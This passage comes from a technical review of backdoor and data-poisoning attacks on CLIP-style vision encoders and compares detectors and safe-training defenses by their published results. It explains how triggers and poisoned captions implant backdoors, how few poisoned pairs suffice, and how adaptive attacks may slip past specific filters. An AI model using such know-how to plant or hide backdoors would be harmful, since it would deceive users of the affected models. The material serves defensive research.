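Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same search on OpenAI's own CLIP text encoder and also found a vector that worked. With that vector in the prompt, an image generator using the encoder produced nearly identical pictures whatever the rest of the prompt described. Nobody is known to have planted this. The team calls it a natural backdoor and compares it to adversarial perturbations that work on any input. A scanner cannot distinguish it from a planted backdoor, though it may be of little use to an attacker who can only type prompts, since there may be no word with that vector.

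To distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the vector it has found. It moves the vector in two perpendicular directions and computes the loss at each point of a grid, which gives a surface. This surface was a smooth, symmetrical bowl for planted backdoors but lopsided and uneven for natural ones. AMDET then measures the curvature at each grid point in two directions, where a positive value means that the surface curves upward, as a bowl does. It flags a model only if at least 80% of these values are positive.

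Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the bowl to the attacker's training, which optimizes the backdoor directly, whereas a natural backdoor is only found by the search. The argument is loose, because the attacker's training adjusts the model's weights and not the inserted vector. The main support for the check is that it works fairly well, though raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also misses some backdoors. In one set of tests on CLIP, a threshold of 60% caught every backdoored model, but more than a third of the flagged models were clean. A threshold of 90% caught 90% of the backdoored models, and about a fifth of the flagged models were clean.

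AMDET's precision and recall for CLIP in the main tests imply a false alarm rate of about 13%, or 40 per 300 clean models. Half of the models in those tests had a backdoor, which is surely a far higher share than on a public model-sharing site. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded models had one, AMDET would catch about nine of them but also flag about 130 clean models, so only around one flagged model in 16 would be backdoored. A flag from such a scanner is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but only weak evidence that somebody has attacked it.

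### When there is a class list again

Jindal and colleagues use CLIP-Inspector to scan CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, in which the provider freezes both encoders and trains only a small network. For each image, this network produces a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" before every class name. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network. The trigger then barely changes the image embedding, but it changes the network's vectors, which move the target class's text embedding closer to the image embedding. DECREE would find nothing because the encoders are clean.

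For each class $c$ on the customer's list, CLIP-Inspector looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than 4/255 and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabeled images that belong to none of the classes, and $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and class $k$. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to class $c$ than to any other class. CLIP-Inspector combines this loss with the pattern's ASR on other images, and flags the model if one class stands out from the rest by at least two standard deviations. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on a data-center graphics card.

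The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with one false alarm among ten clean models and two misses among 40 backdoored ones. All three errors involved datasets whose classes the model itself distinguished poorly, such as types of aircraft. The method also found the backdoors that Jindal and colleagues planted in CLIP's image encoder instead, though they tried only three.

The recovered patterns seem to have a similar effect to the real triggers. When Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on correctly labeled images with the recovered pattern, the average ASR fell from 84.4% to 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. Random patterns lowered it only to 52.7%. Jin and colleagues found that an adapted CLIP-Inspector also works on their dormant backdoor. It flagged all five of their attacked CLIP models, and the repair cut the ASR to 2.15%. These results can't be compared directly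 with those for DECREE, which they tested on a different type of encoder.

Jindal and colleagues' adaptive attacker trains the model to treat slightly altered versions of the trigger as harmless, so that only the exact trigger works. This lowered the attack's own ASR to 64% on average. They report that CLIP-Inspector still found eight of ten such backdoors, but seven may be the fairer count. They reject one detection because the recovered pattern had an ASR below 50%, but seem to have counted another as a success even though its pattern also fell below 50%.

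## Can the user of a suspect encoder recognize a triggered image?

The user of a suspect encoder can often recognize a triggered image because its embedding doesn't match what it shows. For example, a trigger may make the encoder embed a photograph of a cat as an airplane, but the photograph still shows a cat. An input-level defense can look for this mismatch without knowing the trigger or the target, so it can also catch triggers that DECREE misses. The main difficulty is false alarms, because recent detectors of this kind often flag 15% or more of clean images.

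### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, trained a decoder that turns the suspect encoder's embeddings back into images. An embedding loses details such as exact colors and positions, so the decoder also gets a few small patches of the original image. It sees about 10% of the image in training but only about 1% in use, which forces it to rely mainly on the embedding. Given the embedding of an airplane and a few patches of a cat, it might draw a cat-colored airplane or something meaningless. The score is the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction:

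$$\ell(x)=\big\|x-h\big(f(x),\,M\odot x\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the suspect encoder, $h$ is the decoder, and $M\odot x$ is the image with most of its patches hidden. DeDe flags an image if its score is more than 1.5 times the average score in training. The training images need no labels. They can come from a different dataset, or include some triggered images (under 1%).

In Hou and colleagues' own tests, DeDe had an AUROC of at least 0.91 against five attacks, including DRUPE, which spreads triggered embeddings among clean ones so that they don't form a dense region. Against CTRL, however, the team adapted the decoder's training to the attack by adding embeddings of random noise and showing more of each image. A defender who didn't know the attack would have no reason to do this.

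DeDe did much worse in later tests. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it caught only 7% of triggered images in an attack on the image encoder of a multimodal language model. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) also got poor results, which they attributed to image size because large reconstructions come out blurry. Image size can't be the whole explanation, since Hou and colleagues had used images of the same size, 224 × 224 pixels, in their CLIP tests.

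Another problem is that the decoder can rely on the visible patches and largely ignore the embedding, as Chen, Gui and colleagues found. In a test on small images of traffic signs, they shrank the trigger to 4 pixels across, which left more of the clean image for the decoder to use. The reconstructions then looked much like the originals, and DeDe's AUROC fell to 0.82, although the attack still worked 96% of the time.

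DEFUSE, the detector that Chen, Gui and colleagues propose, gives the generator no patches. It starts from Stable Diffusion XL, which has already learned what natural images look like. A small added layer converts the suspect encoder's embedding into four vectors, which replace the text prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts this layer and parts of the cross-attention, using the usual noise-prediction loss on clean images. The fine-tuned generator then draws a new picture of whatever the embedding represents.

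This picture won't match the original pixel by pixel even when the embedding is correct, because the embedding doesn't record where everything was. Differences in position can greatly increase pixel distance. For example, shifting a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, at a squared distance of 4 from the original. A plain gray row of 0.5s is at a squared distance of only 1, so it counts as the better reconstruction by this measure. Pixel error also depends on how busy an image is. In 150,000 ordinary images, simple statistics such as contrast and texture explained about half of the variation in pixel error, so a pixel-based detector tends to flag cluttered photographs.

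DEFUSE therefore compares meaning. It passes the original image and the generated one through a trusted reference encoder $\phi$, normally the public image encoder DINOv2, and computes

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(\hat x)\big)$$

where $\hat x$ is the generated image. It flags the input if this cosine similarity is below 0.1. Against BadEncoder, the comparison by DINOv2 gave an AUROC of 0.93, while pixel distance between the same pairs of images gave 0.69.

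The table shows DeDe's original results alongside those from the comparison by Chen, Gui and colleagues, who report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This measure summarizes how many triggered images a detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, random guessing scores about 0.5, as it does for AUROC.

| Attack | DeDe, original test (AUROC) | DeDe, retest (AUPRC) | DEFUSE (AUPRC) |
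|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CTRL (faint pattern) | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Poisoned captions (Carlini and Terzis) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP (optimized patch) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| SSL-Backdoor | not tested | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| BLTO (optimized trigger) | not tested | 0.52 | 0.88 |

DEFUSE found 76% to 98% of the triggered images, depending on the attack. If half the images had triggers, its precision figures imply that it also flagged 8% to 23% of the clean ones. It was worse at cleaning a dataset in which only 1% of the images were triggered. When allowed to discard 10% of the data, it removed 93% of the triggered images for the poisoned-caption attack but only 39% for BadEncoder. Training an extra classifier using 10,000 clean images raised both figures above 99%.

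In the adaptive test, the attacker adds a faint perturbation, at most 16/255 per pixel value, to raise the DINOv2 similarity between the original and generated images. This lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before the check brought it back to 0.90. That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker had not prepared for the noise and could have optimized the perturbation to survive it. Chen, Gui and colleagues also don't report whether the perturbed images still activated the backdoor. The perturbation could make the two images agree by pushing the suspect encoder's embedding back toward the right class, which would defeat the attack.

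### Asking other encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's embedding of an image directly with trusted encoders' embeddings of the same image, without generating a picture. It relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained independently come to represent the same images as similar. If several trusted encoders place an image near cats and the suspect encoder places it near airplanes, somebody may have tampered with the suspect encoder.

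The embeddings can't be compared as they stand, because each encoder has its own dimensions and axes. A trained network first converts them into vectors of a common size. The defense then computes an energy $E$, which is low when the suspect's embedding fits the others:

$$-E=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h^s,h^{r_k})+\beta$$

Here $h^s$ is the converted vector for the suspect encoder, $h^{r_k}$ is the converted vector for reference encoder $k$, and $K$ is the number of references. Training sets the positive scale $\alpha$ and the offset $\beta$. The standard setup uses DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a public model similar to CLIP, as its two references.

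The network learns from clean images only. In a matched example, all the embeddings come from one image. In a mismatched example, some come from a different image, as when the suspect has embedded a cat and the references a bridge. The loss for one matched example and $M$ mismatched ones is

$$-\log\sigma(-E)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

which pushes the energy down for matches and up for mismatches. With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$, for example, a match with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 has an energy of −3.5, and the network gives it a 97% chance of being a match. A mismatch with cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 has an energy of 3.5 and gets a 3% chance.

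Chen, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far apart the average energies are, for an ideal energy function $E^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*]\ \ge\ I(Z^s;Z^r)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect's embedding $Z^s$ and the reference embeddings $Z^r$, which measures how much knowing the references reduces uncertainty about the suspect's embedding. Apart from a term that cancels, $E^*$ is $-\log p(z^s\mid z^r)$, the surprise at seeing the suspect's embedding given the references. For matched pairs, the average surprise is the conditional entropy $H(Z^s\mid Z^r)$. For mismatched pairs, the references carry no information about the suspect's embedding, so the average is at least $H(Z^s)$. The two averages therefore differ by at least $H(Z^s)-H(Z^s\mid Z^r)$, which is the mutual information.

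A second result uses the gap to derive a lower bound on detection AUROC. If $\gamma$ is the gap for the trained network and $\kappa$ bounds the spread of the energies, the AUROC is at least $1-2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$. A gap of $6\kappa$ would guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.978.

Both results are about random mismatches, but the mismatches a backdoor produces aren't random, because the attacker chooses the target. They could choose one close to the images they plan to alter, such as "bus" for photographs of trucks. The embeddings would then disagree much less than those of two random images. The attacker could also train the triggered embeddings to have low energy. The proof therefore gives a reason why the method can work, but the evidence that it detects backdoors comes from experiments.

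The defense can also repair an embedding, which the paper calls purification. A second network learns to use the references as a guide to remove random noise added to the suspect encoder's clean embeddings. It then moves a suspicious embedding step by step toward one that fits the references, so the user gets a usable result rather than only a warning. Across seven attacks on encoders trained on images alone, purification lowered the average ASR from 99.18% to 3.43%. The later classifier's accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, compared with 77.47% on clean images. For two attacks on CLIP, the average ASR fell to zero and accuracy on triggered images was 54.80%.

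A defense can lower the ASR without restoring the correct embedding. Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried to purify embeddings with DeDe's decoder, by adjusting each embedding until the decoder's reconstruction looked more like the image. Against BadEncoder, one setting lowered the ASR from 100% to 22.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 47.4%. At most 0.2% of the triggered images were classified correctly in any setting. The decoder helped move embeddings away from the attacker's target but not toward the true class.

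DEFUSE can also purify images by adding some noise to each one and regenerating it from the noisy version. This cut the ASR of the poisoned-caption attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on the triggered images reached only 22.0%.

### Covering parts of the image

Huang and colleagues' detector, BackdoorIDS, needs no second encoder, extra data or training. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and covers the squares one at a time in random order, recording the embedding after each step. A clean image's embedding changes gradually. With a triggered image, the encoder attends almost entirely to the trigger, so the embedding hardly changes until the covered squares hide enough of the trigger to disable it. Then the encoder responds to the rest of the image, and the embedding changes abruptly.

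BackdoorIDS finds the jump by clustering the embeddings from the first three quarters of the sequence. It measures the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, multiplies it by a fixed factor (5 for small encoders, 50 for CLIP), and uses the result as the radius within which embeddings count as neighbors. Suppose the factor is 5. If a triggered image has an average distance of 0.002, its radius is 0.01, and a jump of 0.3 splits its embeddings into separate groups. If a clean image has an average distance of 0.02, its radius is 0.1, and steps of about 0.02 keep its embeddings in one group. BackdoorIDS flags any image with more than one group.

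BackdoorIDS caught between 83% and 97% of the triggered images in five tests, including 97% in the attack where DeDe caught 7%. The lowest figure was for DRUPE, where about half of the missed images had failed to activate the backdoor. But it also flagged between 17% and 28% of the clean images. In one test on CLIP, where 2,500 of 50,000 images carried a trigger, it caught about 2,400 of them but also flagged about 12,200 clean images, so only one in six flagged images was triggered. Using a coarser 8 × 8 grid in this test reduced the false alarm rate from 26% to 7%, but also lowered the detection rate from 96% to 86%. This is probably a better tradeoff for most users.

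Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS with noisy and compressed images but not with an adaptive attack. An attacker might train the backdoor to weaken gradually as the trigger disappears, which would remove the jump.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, which finds a trigger by covering parts of the image and then paints over it. CLIPGuard hides one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the cells that moved the embedding most, and CLIPGuard fills in each outlined region. It treats a region as a trigger if filling it in moves the embedding far and makes the image less similar to the captions that CLIP had ranked highest. CLIP then receives the repainted image. With an 8 × 8 grid, the whole process took about a second per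 image on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

On that subset, CLIPGuard lowered the average ASR of four older attacks from 98.07% to 4.18%, and clean accuracy from 58.26% to 54.69%. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because hiding a clean image's main object also moves its embedding a long way. It is puzzling that the ASR of a semi-transparent pattern blended over the image fell from 99.40% to 5.92%, because the pattern has no obvious region to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain this result and did not test an adaptive attack.

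### Why keep the suspect encoder?

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both need encoders that the defender trusts, so the defender could just use those encoders and discard the suspect one. This objection is hard to answer for purification, because the purified embedding is largely an estimate, based on the trusted encoders, of what the suspect encoder should have produced. The defender has to run the trusted encoders on every image anyway, so building the classifier directly on their embeddings would be simpler and take less computation. Chen, Dong and colleagues don't compare their defense with such a classifier, so their results don't show that the suspect encoder adds anything.

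The suspect encoder is still needed when a system that would be expensive to rebuild depends on its particular embeddings. LLaVA's language model, for instance, would need retraining to use DINOv2's features instead of CLIP's, and a company with a search index of a billion stored embeddings would have to recompute them all. In such cases, checking each incoming image may well cost less than replacing the encoder.

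A specialized encoder may also be better at its task than any public reference. A hospital's encoder for scans could distinguish diseases that DINOv2 cannot, though DINOv2 might still be enough to detect a chest scan that has the embedding of a knee. Detection suits this case better than purification because the hospital keeps the specialized embedding of every image that passes. But references provide less information about the correct embedding when they are worse at distinguishing images of the subject, so a switch between two similar diseases could go unnoticed. After fine-tuning on everyday photographs, DEFUSE reached an AUROC of 0.90 on chest X-rays and 0.98 on images of skin lesions, but those tests did not establish that it can protect an encoder specialized in medical images.

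The objection doesn't apply to BackdoorIDS, which uses only the suspect encoder, or to DeDe, which trains its own decoder. CLIPGuard needs no trusted encoder either, though it relies on a segmentation model and, for larger images, a diffusion model that fills in the gaps.

A reference encoder may also have a backdoor. This matters mainly if the same trigger activates it and steers it toward the same target, since both encoders then give the same wrong result. DEFUSE looks vulnerable to this because it has only one reference, DINOv2. If the trigger made both the suspect encoder and DINOv2 encode the input as a banana, DEFUSE would generate an image of a banana, DINOv2 would rate it as similar to the input, and the input would pass.

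Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the problem with four references. The ASR after purification was zero when all four were clean or when any one except SigLIP2 was compromised, but compromising SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%. With two compromised references, the ASR was at most 0.5% if SigLIP2 was clean and between 46% and 78% if it was not. With all four compromised, it was 100%. The defense evidently depends heavily on SigLIP2, so adding references protects it less than one would expect from their number. The standard setup, which has only SigLIP2 and DINOv2, is probably even more fragile.

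## Can an encoder be trained safely on poisoned web data?

Developers can often train a clean encoder on poisoned web data, either by filtering out the poisoned examples or by changing the training so that the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Both are data-level defenses, so they can't help a user who only downloads the finished encoder. The best filter for CLIP removes nearly all the poison in published tests, but those tests cover only a few million image-caption pairs. The same filter seems to fail for encoders trained on images alone.

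### How little poison an attack needs

Carlini and Terzis tested two attacks on CLIP models trained on 3 million image-caption pairs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular image, without a trigger, by adding copies of that image with captions about the wrong class. With three such pairs, or 0.0001% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. A backdoor needs more poisoned pairs because it has to work on any image with the trigger. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, a trigger patch covering less than 1% of the image had an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification.

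Later papers often quote these figures loosely. Chen, Gui and colleagues, for example, cite the work for a rate of 0.001%, which matches neither result. Success at a given rate also varies between tests. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also poisoned 0.01% of the data but got an ASR of 100%. The captions may explain the difference. Huang, Erfani and colleagues used templates such as "a photo of a banana", which zero-shot classification also uses, while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the training data.

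The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000. With 75 pairs, the attack weakened only once the dataset had more than a million. If the number does matter more, collecting more data gives little protection, and an attacker might need to poison far less than 0.01% of a dataset as large as OpenAI's. Carlini and Terzis didn't test backdoors at that scale, though.

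Encoders trained on images alone seem to need much more poison, probably because no caption ties the trigger to the target. In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger patch on half or all of the images in one category, which is 0.5% or 1% of a dataset with 100 equally sized categories.

### Searching for patches that move other images

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, built a filter called PatchSearch for such image-only attacks. The developer first trains an encoder on the suspect data. PatchSearch then uses this encoder to find patches that drag other images into one cluster:

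1. It groups the training images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings.
2. It picks two images from each cluster and finds the region of 60 × 60 pixels that did most to place each image there. It pastes this region onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
3. It drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats the second step with new images until no clusters are left.
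4. It pastes the 20 highest-scoring patches onto training images and trains a classifier to distinguish these from unaltered images. It then deletes every training image that the classifier flags.

A cat's ear might move a few of the 1,000 images, but a trigger should move many more. The search scores only about 6% of the dataset, so the classifier has to find most of the poisoned images. The developer doesn't know the trigger's size but can try several region sizes and choose the one whose scores vary most relative to their average.

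Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images. They used a vision transformer (ViT-B) and a smaller convolutional network (ResNet-18) as encoders.

| Encoder and share of poisoned images | ASR before and after filtering | Accuracy on triggered images before and after | Same accuracy for a never-poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 0.5% | 34.5% → 0.8% | 46.9% → 64.5% | 64.6% |
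| ViT-B, 1% | 51.2% → 1.5% | 37.7% → 63.7% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-18, 0.5% | 42.0% → 0.7% | 35.3% → 61.5% | 60.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images, and roughly half of the images it deleted were clean. It deleted more images from a dataset without any poison, discarding about 6,000 clean images, or 5%, presumably because the classifier had only ordinary patches to learn from. This reduced accuracy only slightly, but a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to accept the loss.

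PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the image, so it isn't suited to a faint pattern like CTRL's. It also works poorly when the backdoor is weak. In another ResNet-18 encoder, trained by a different method, the ASR was only 14.2% and PatchSearch could not find the poison reliably. Tejankar and colleagues therefore filtered the data with the more vulnerable ViT-B and trained the ResNet-18 on the remaining data, which reduced its ASR to 0.8%.

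A simpler defense, i-CutMix, pastes a random piece of another image into each training image. This seems to make the encoder rely on the whole image instead of one small region. It lowered the ASR of the ViT-B trained with 0.5% poison from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised its clean accuracy by five points. Using both defenses reduced the ASR to 0.4%, close to the 0.5% of a model trained without poison.

### Keeping CLIP from learning the wrong captions

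Another approach leaves the poisoned pairs in the dataset but prevents CLIP from linking the images to the attacker's captions. RoCLIP, the defense proposed in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), relies on the embeddings of a clean image and its caption becoming similar faster than those of a poisoned pair. Early in training, the embedding of a deer photograph captioned as a truck is still far from the embeddings of other captions about trucks.

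RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption embeddings 2% the size of the dataset. Each new batch adds its captions to the pool and replaces the oldest. On every third pass through the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the closest caption in the pool instead of its own. The deer will probably get a caption about animals, and a clean image will often get one similar to its own. The other passes use the original pairs, because the borrowed captions are less accurate. RoCLIP also randomly crops and recolors the images and changes some words in the captions.

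On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the ASR of a patch backdoor from 78% to zero, and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%. The pool may not be the only cause. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, the random changes to images and captions alone lowered the backdoor's ASR from 42.3% to 0.33%. These changes also improved accuracy, while the pool alone slightly reduced it.

The same team later designed SafeCLIP to keep poisoned pairs out of the CLIP loss from the start (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024, *Better Safe than Sorry*). They found that after one epoch of ordinary training with 0.01% poison, the images and captions in poisoned pairs were already as similar as those in clean pairs. SafeCLIP therefore begins with five epochs in which the model compares images only with images and captions only with captions. If a deer image has a false caption about a truck, the image moves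 toward other deer images and the caption toward other truck captions. One epoch of CLIP training at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate then links images and captions just enough to compare them.

SafeCLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and caption in each pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. A pair goes into the safe set if its probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average is above 0.9. On a million pairs, the safe set started with 11.4% of the data, and its poison rate was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the whole dataset. SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set, but continues to train the encoders on the risky set's images and captions separately. After each epoch, it ranks all the pairs again and lets the safe set grow by 1% of the data.

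In Yang and colleagues' tests on 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP lowered the attack success rate of targeted poisoning and four backdoor attacks from 58–100% to at most 0.3%. Average accuracy rose slightly, and training took about 30% longer. The separation broke down when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

Yang and colleagues also report that RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, averaged over ten datasets, and the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the embeddings by 8.3 points. Their earlier paper had reported that RoCLIP improved the accuracy of such classifiers, but the settings differed. In the later test, RoCLIP borrowed captions every second epoch instead of every third, to withstand more poison, and it trained for 24 epochs while ordinary CLIP trained for 48. RoCLIP becomes easier to poison with longer training, so the short run is arguably part of the defense,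 but the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the borrowed captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found a smaller loss. In their patch test, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 12.8% with RoCLIP, 17.2% with SafeCLIP and 17.0% with ordinary training.

### Filtering by local density

Huang, Erfani and colleagues remove suspicious pairs by measuring how isolated their images are in the embedding space. Their filter compares images in random batches of 2,048, so if 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image therefore usually has no other poisoned images near it, and the trigger has pulled it away from the clean ones. DECREE can instead look for a dense region of triggered images because it stamps its patch on every image.

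The developer first trains CLIP normally on the untrusted data and then embeds each batch. The simplest score for an image $q$ is $d_k(q)$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, with $k=16$ by default. A second score, the density ratio, compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbor:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of $q$. The ratio is near 1 when an image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors', and well above 1 when the image is isolated. This allows for some ordinary subjects being rarer than others.

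Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with five clean images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and one poisoned image at 10, and let $k=2$.

| Image | Nearest two | Distance to the second | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | (1/1 + 1/1) / 2 = 1 |
| Clean, at 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 | (2/1 + 2/1) / 2 = 2 |
| Poisoned, at 10 | 4 and 3 | 7 | (7/2 + 7/1) / 2 = 5.25 |

Both scores identify the poisoned image. If two more poisoned images are added at 10.1 and 10.2, each poisoned image has two others close by, so its distance drops to 0.2 or less and its density ratio is at most 1.5, which makes the poison hard to detect. With $k=3$, the neighborhood extends beyond the poisoned group, so the distance for poisoned images rises to at least 6, compared with 2 or 3 for clean ones. The density ratio still fails because two of each poisoned image's three neighbors are also poisoned.

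Huang, Erfani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of poison in a patch attack:

| Share poisoned | Average per batch | $k$ | AUROC, distance | AUROC, density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The filter detected poisoned images almost perfectly even when 5% of the data was poisoned. At that rate, each poisoned image shares its batch with about 100 other poisoned images, so its 16 nearest neighbors could all be poisoned. Rarity therefore can't be the only thing that makes poisoned images stand out. High rates matter less in practice, because poisoning 5% of a web-scale dataset would be very expensive.

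To test the filter as a defense, the team removed the 10% of pairs with the most isolated images and trained a new model on the rest. They measured isolation with a variant of the density ratio that adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. The table compares the new model's ASR with that of models trained on all the data with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Density filter |
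|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch on images that fit their captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Targeted poisoning of one image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SafeCLIP did far worse here than in its developers' tests, where its ASR was 0.3% for the overlaid picture and 0% for targeted poisoning. The templated captions may have made the backdoors harder to stop. They can't explain the result for targeted poisoning, because both teams took the captions for that attack from the training data. However, Huang, Erfani and colleagues tried targeted poisoning with only one image.

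Deleting a tenth of the data lowered zero-shot accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so false alarms do little harm to accuracy. In the 0.01% patch attack, a threshold that caught 95% of the poison also flagged 0.25% of the clean images. In the dataset of 2.3 million pairs, the filter would flag about 220 poisoned images and some 5,700 clean ones.

The choice of encoder also affects detection. The density ratio's AUROC for the patch attack was 0.999 with a ResNet-50 but 0.964 with a ViT, even though the ViT's data contained more poison. As with PatchSearch, a developer can filter the data with one encoder and train another on the filtered data.

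### What the filter found in ordinary web data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran the filter on Conceptual Captions, a public web dataset of about 3 million pairs, without adding any poison. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available" but still had the original picture's caption. A model learns nothing useful from such pairs, which helps explain why discarding 10% of the data did so little harm.

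They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the data, more than a deliberate backdoor requires. The team suspected a natural backdoor and used an adapted version of Neural Cleanse to search for a patch that makes CLIP match any image to that caption. The patch they recovered had an ASR of 92.4% on their own model. A patch recovered from a public model trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs reached 98.9%.

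To check whether such a search could find a strong patch for any caption, the team ran it twice more for "a photo of great white shark" and got attack success rates of only 45.4% and 13.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random pixels. Still, the result suggests that ordinary repetition on the web can create a trigger without an attacker.

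### Where density filtering may fail

Chen, Gui and colleagues object that the density signal does not hold for contrastive encoders trained on images alone. In their tests, density filtering had an AUPRC of 0.96 against poisoned captions in CLIP, but only 0.52 against SSL-Backdoor and 0.51 against BLTO on image-only encoders, where chance is about 0.5. Half of the test images seem to have carried triggers, which is a hard case for a method that looks for rare outliers. But when only 1% were poisoned, density filtering again stopped only the poisoned-caption attack. SSL-Backdoor and BLTO probably evade it because they put the trigger on pictures of the target category, so a poisoned airplane can stay among the clean ones.

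An attacker can target CLIP in a similar way by putting the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target. In Huang, Erfani and colleagues' tests, the density ratio's AUROC for this attack was 0.971 with a ResNet-50 on the smaller dataset and 0.897 on the 12-million-pair dataset. With a ViT, the AUROC was only 0.715, although the attack worked just 19% of the time.

Their adaptive test was less informative. It added a penalty for isolated triggered images to the training loss, which someone who only poisons data can't do, and the penalty made the poison even easier to detect. Such an attacker would instead choose images and captions that blend in. *BadCLIP++* (2026) presents such an attack and reports that data filters miss some of its poisoned pairs and that most safe-training methods only partly stop such attacks. The attacker can also poison the captions, as in *ToxicTextCLIP*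 (2025), but the density filter scores only the images.

Newer training methods compare images and captions in more detail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that RoCLIP and SafeCLIP miss mismatches because they use one embedding for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Their method, OTCCLIP, also gives each image a new caption from a pool, but chooses it by matching parts of the image to individual words. Apart from a smoothing term, the cost of a match is

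$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

where $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between image region $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is the share of the total weight that links them. The weights for each region and each word must add up to fixed amounts, so a caption can't get a low cost by matching one region well and ignoring the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that OTCCLIP reduced the ASR to zero in most cases, with better accuracy than the earlier methods. They also note that at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean data in its risky set.

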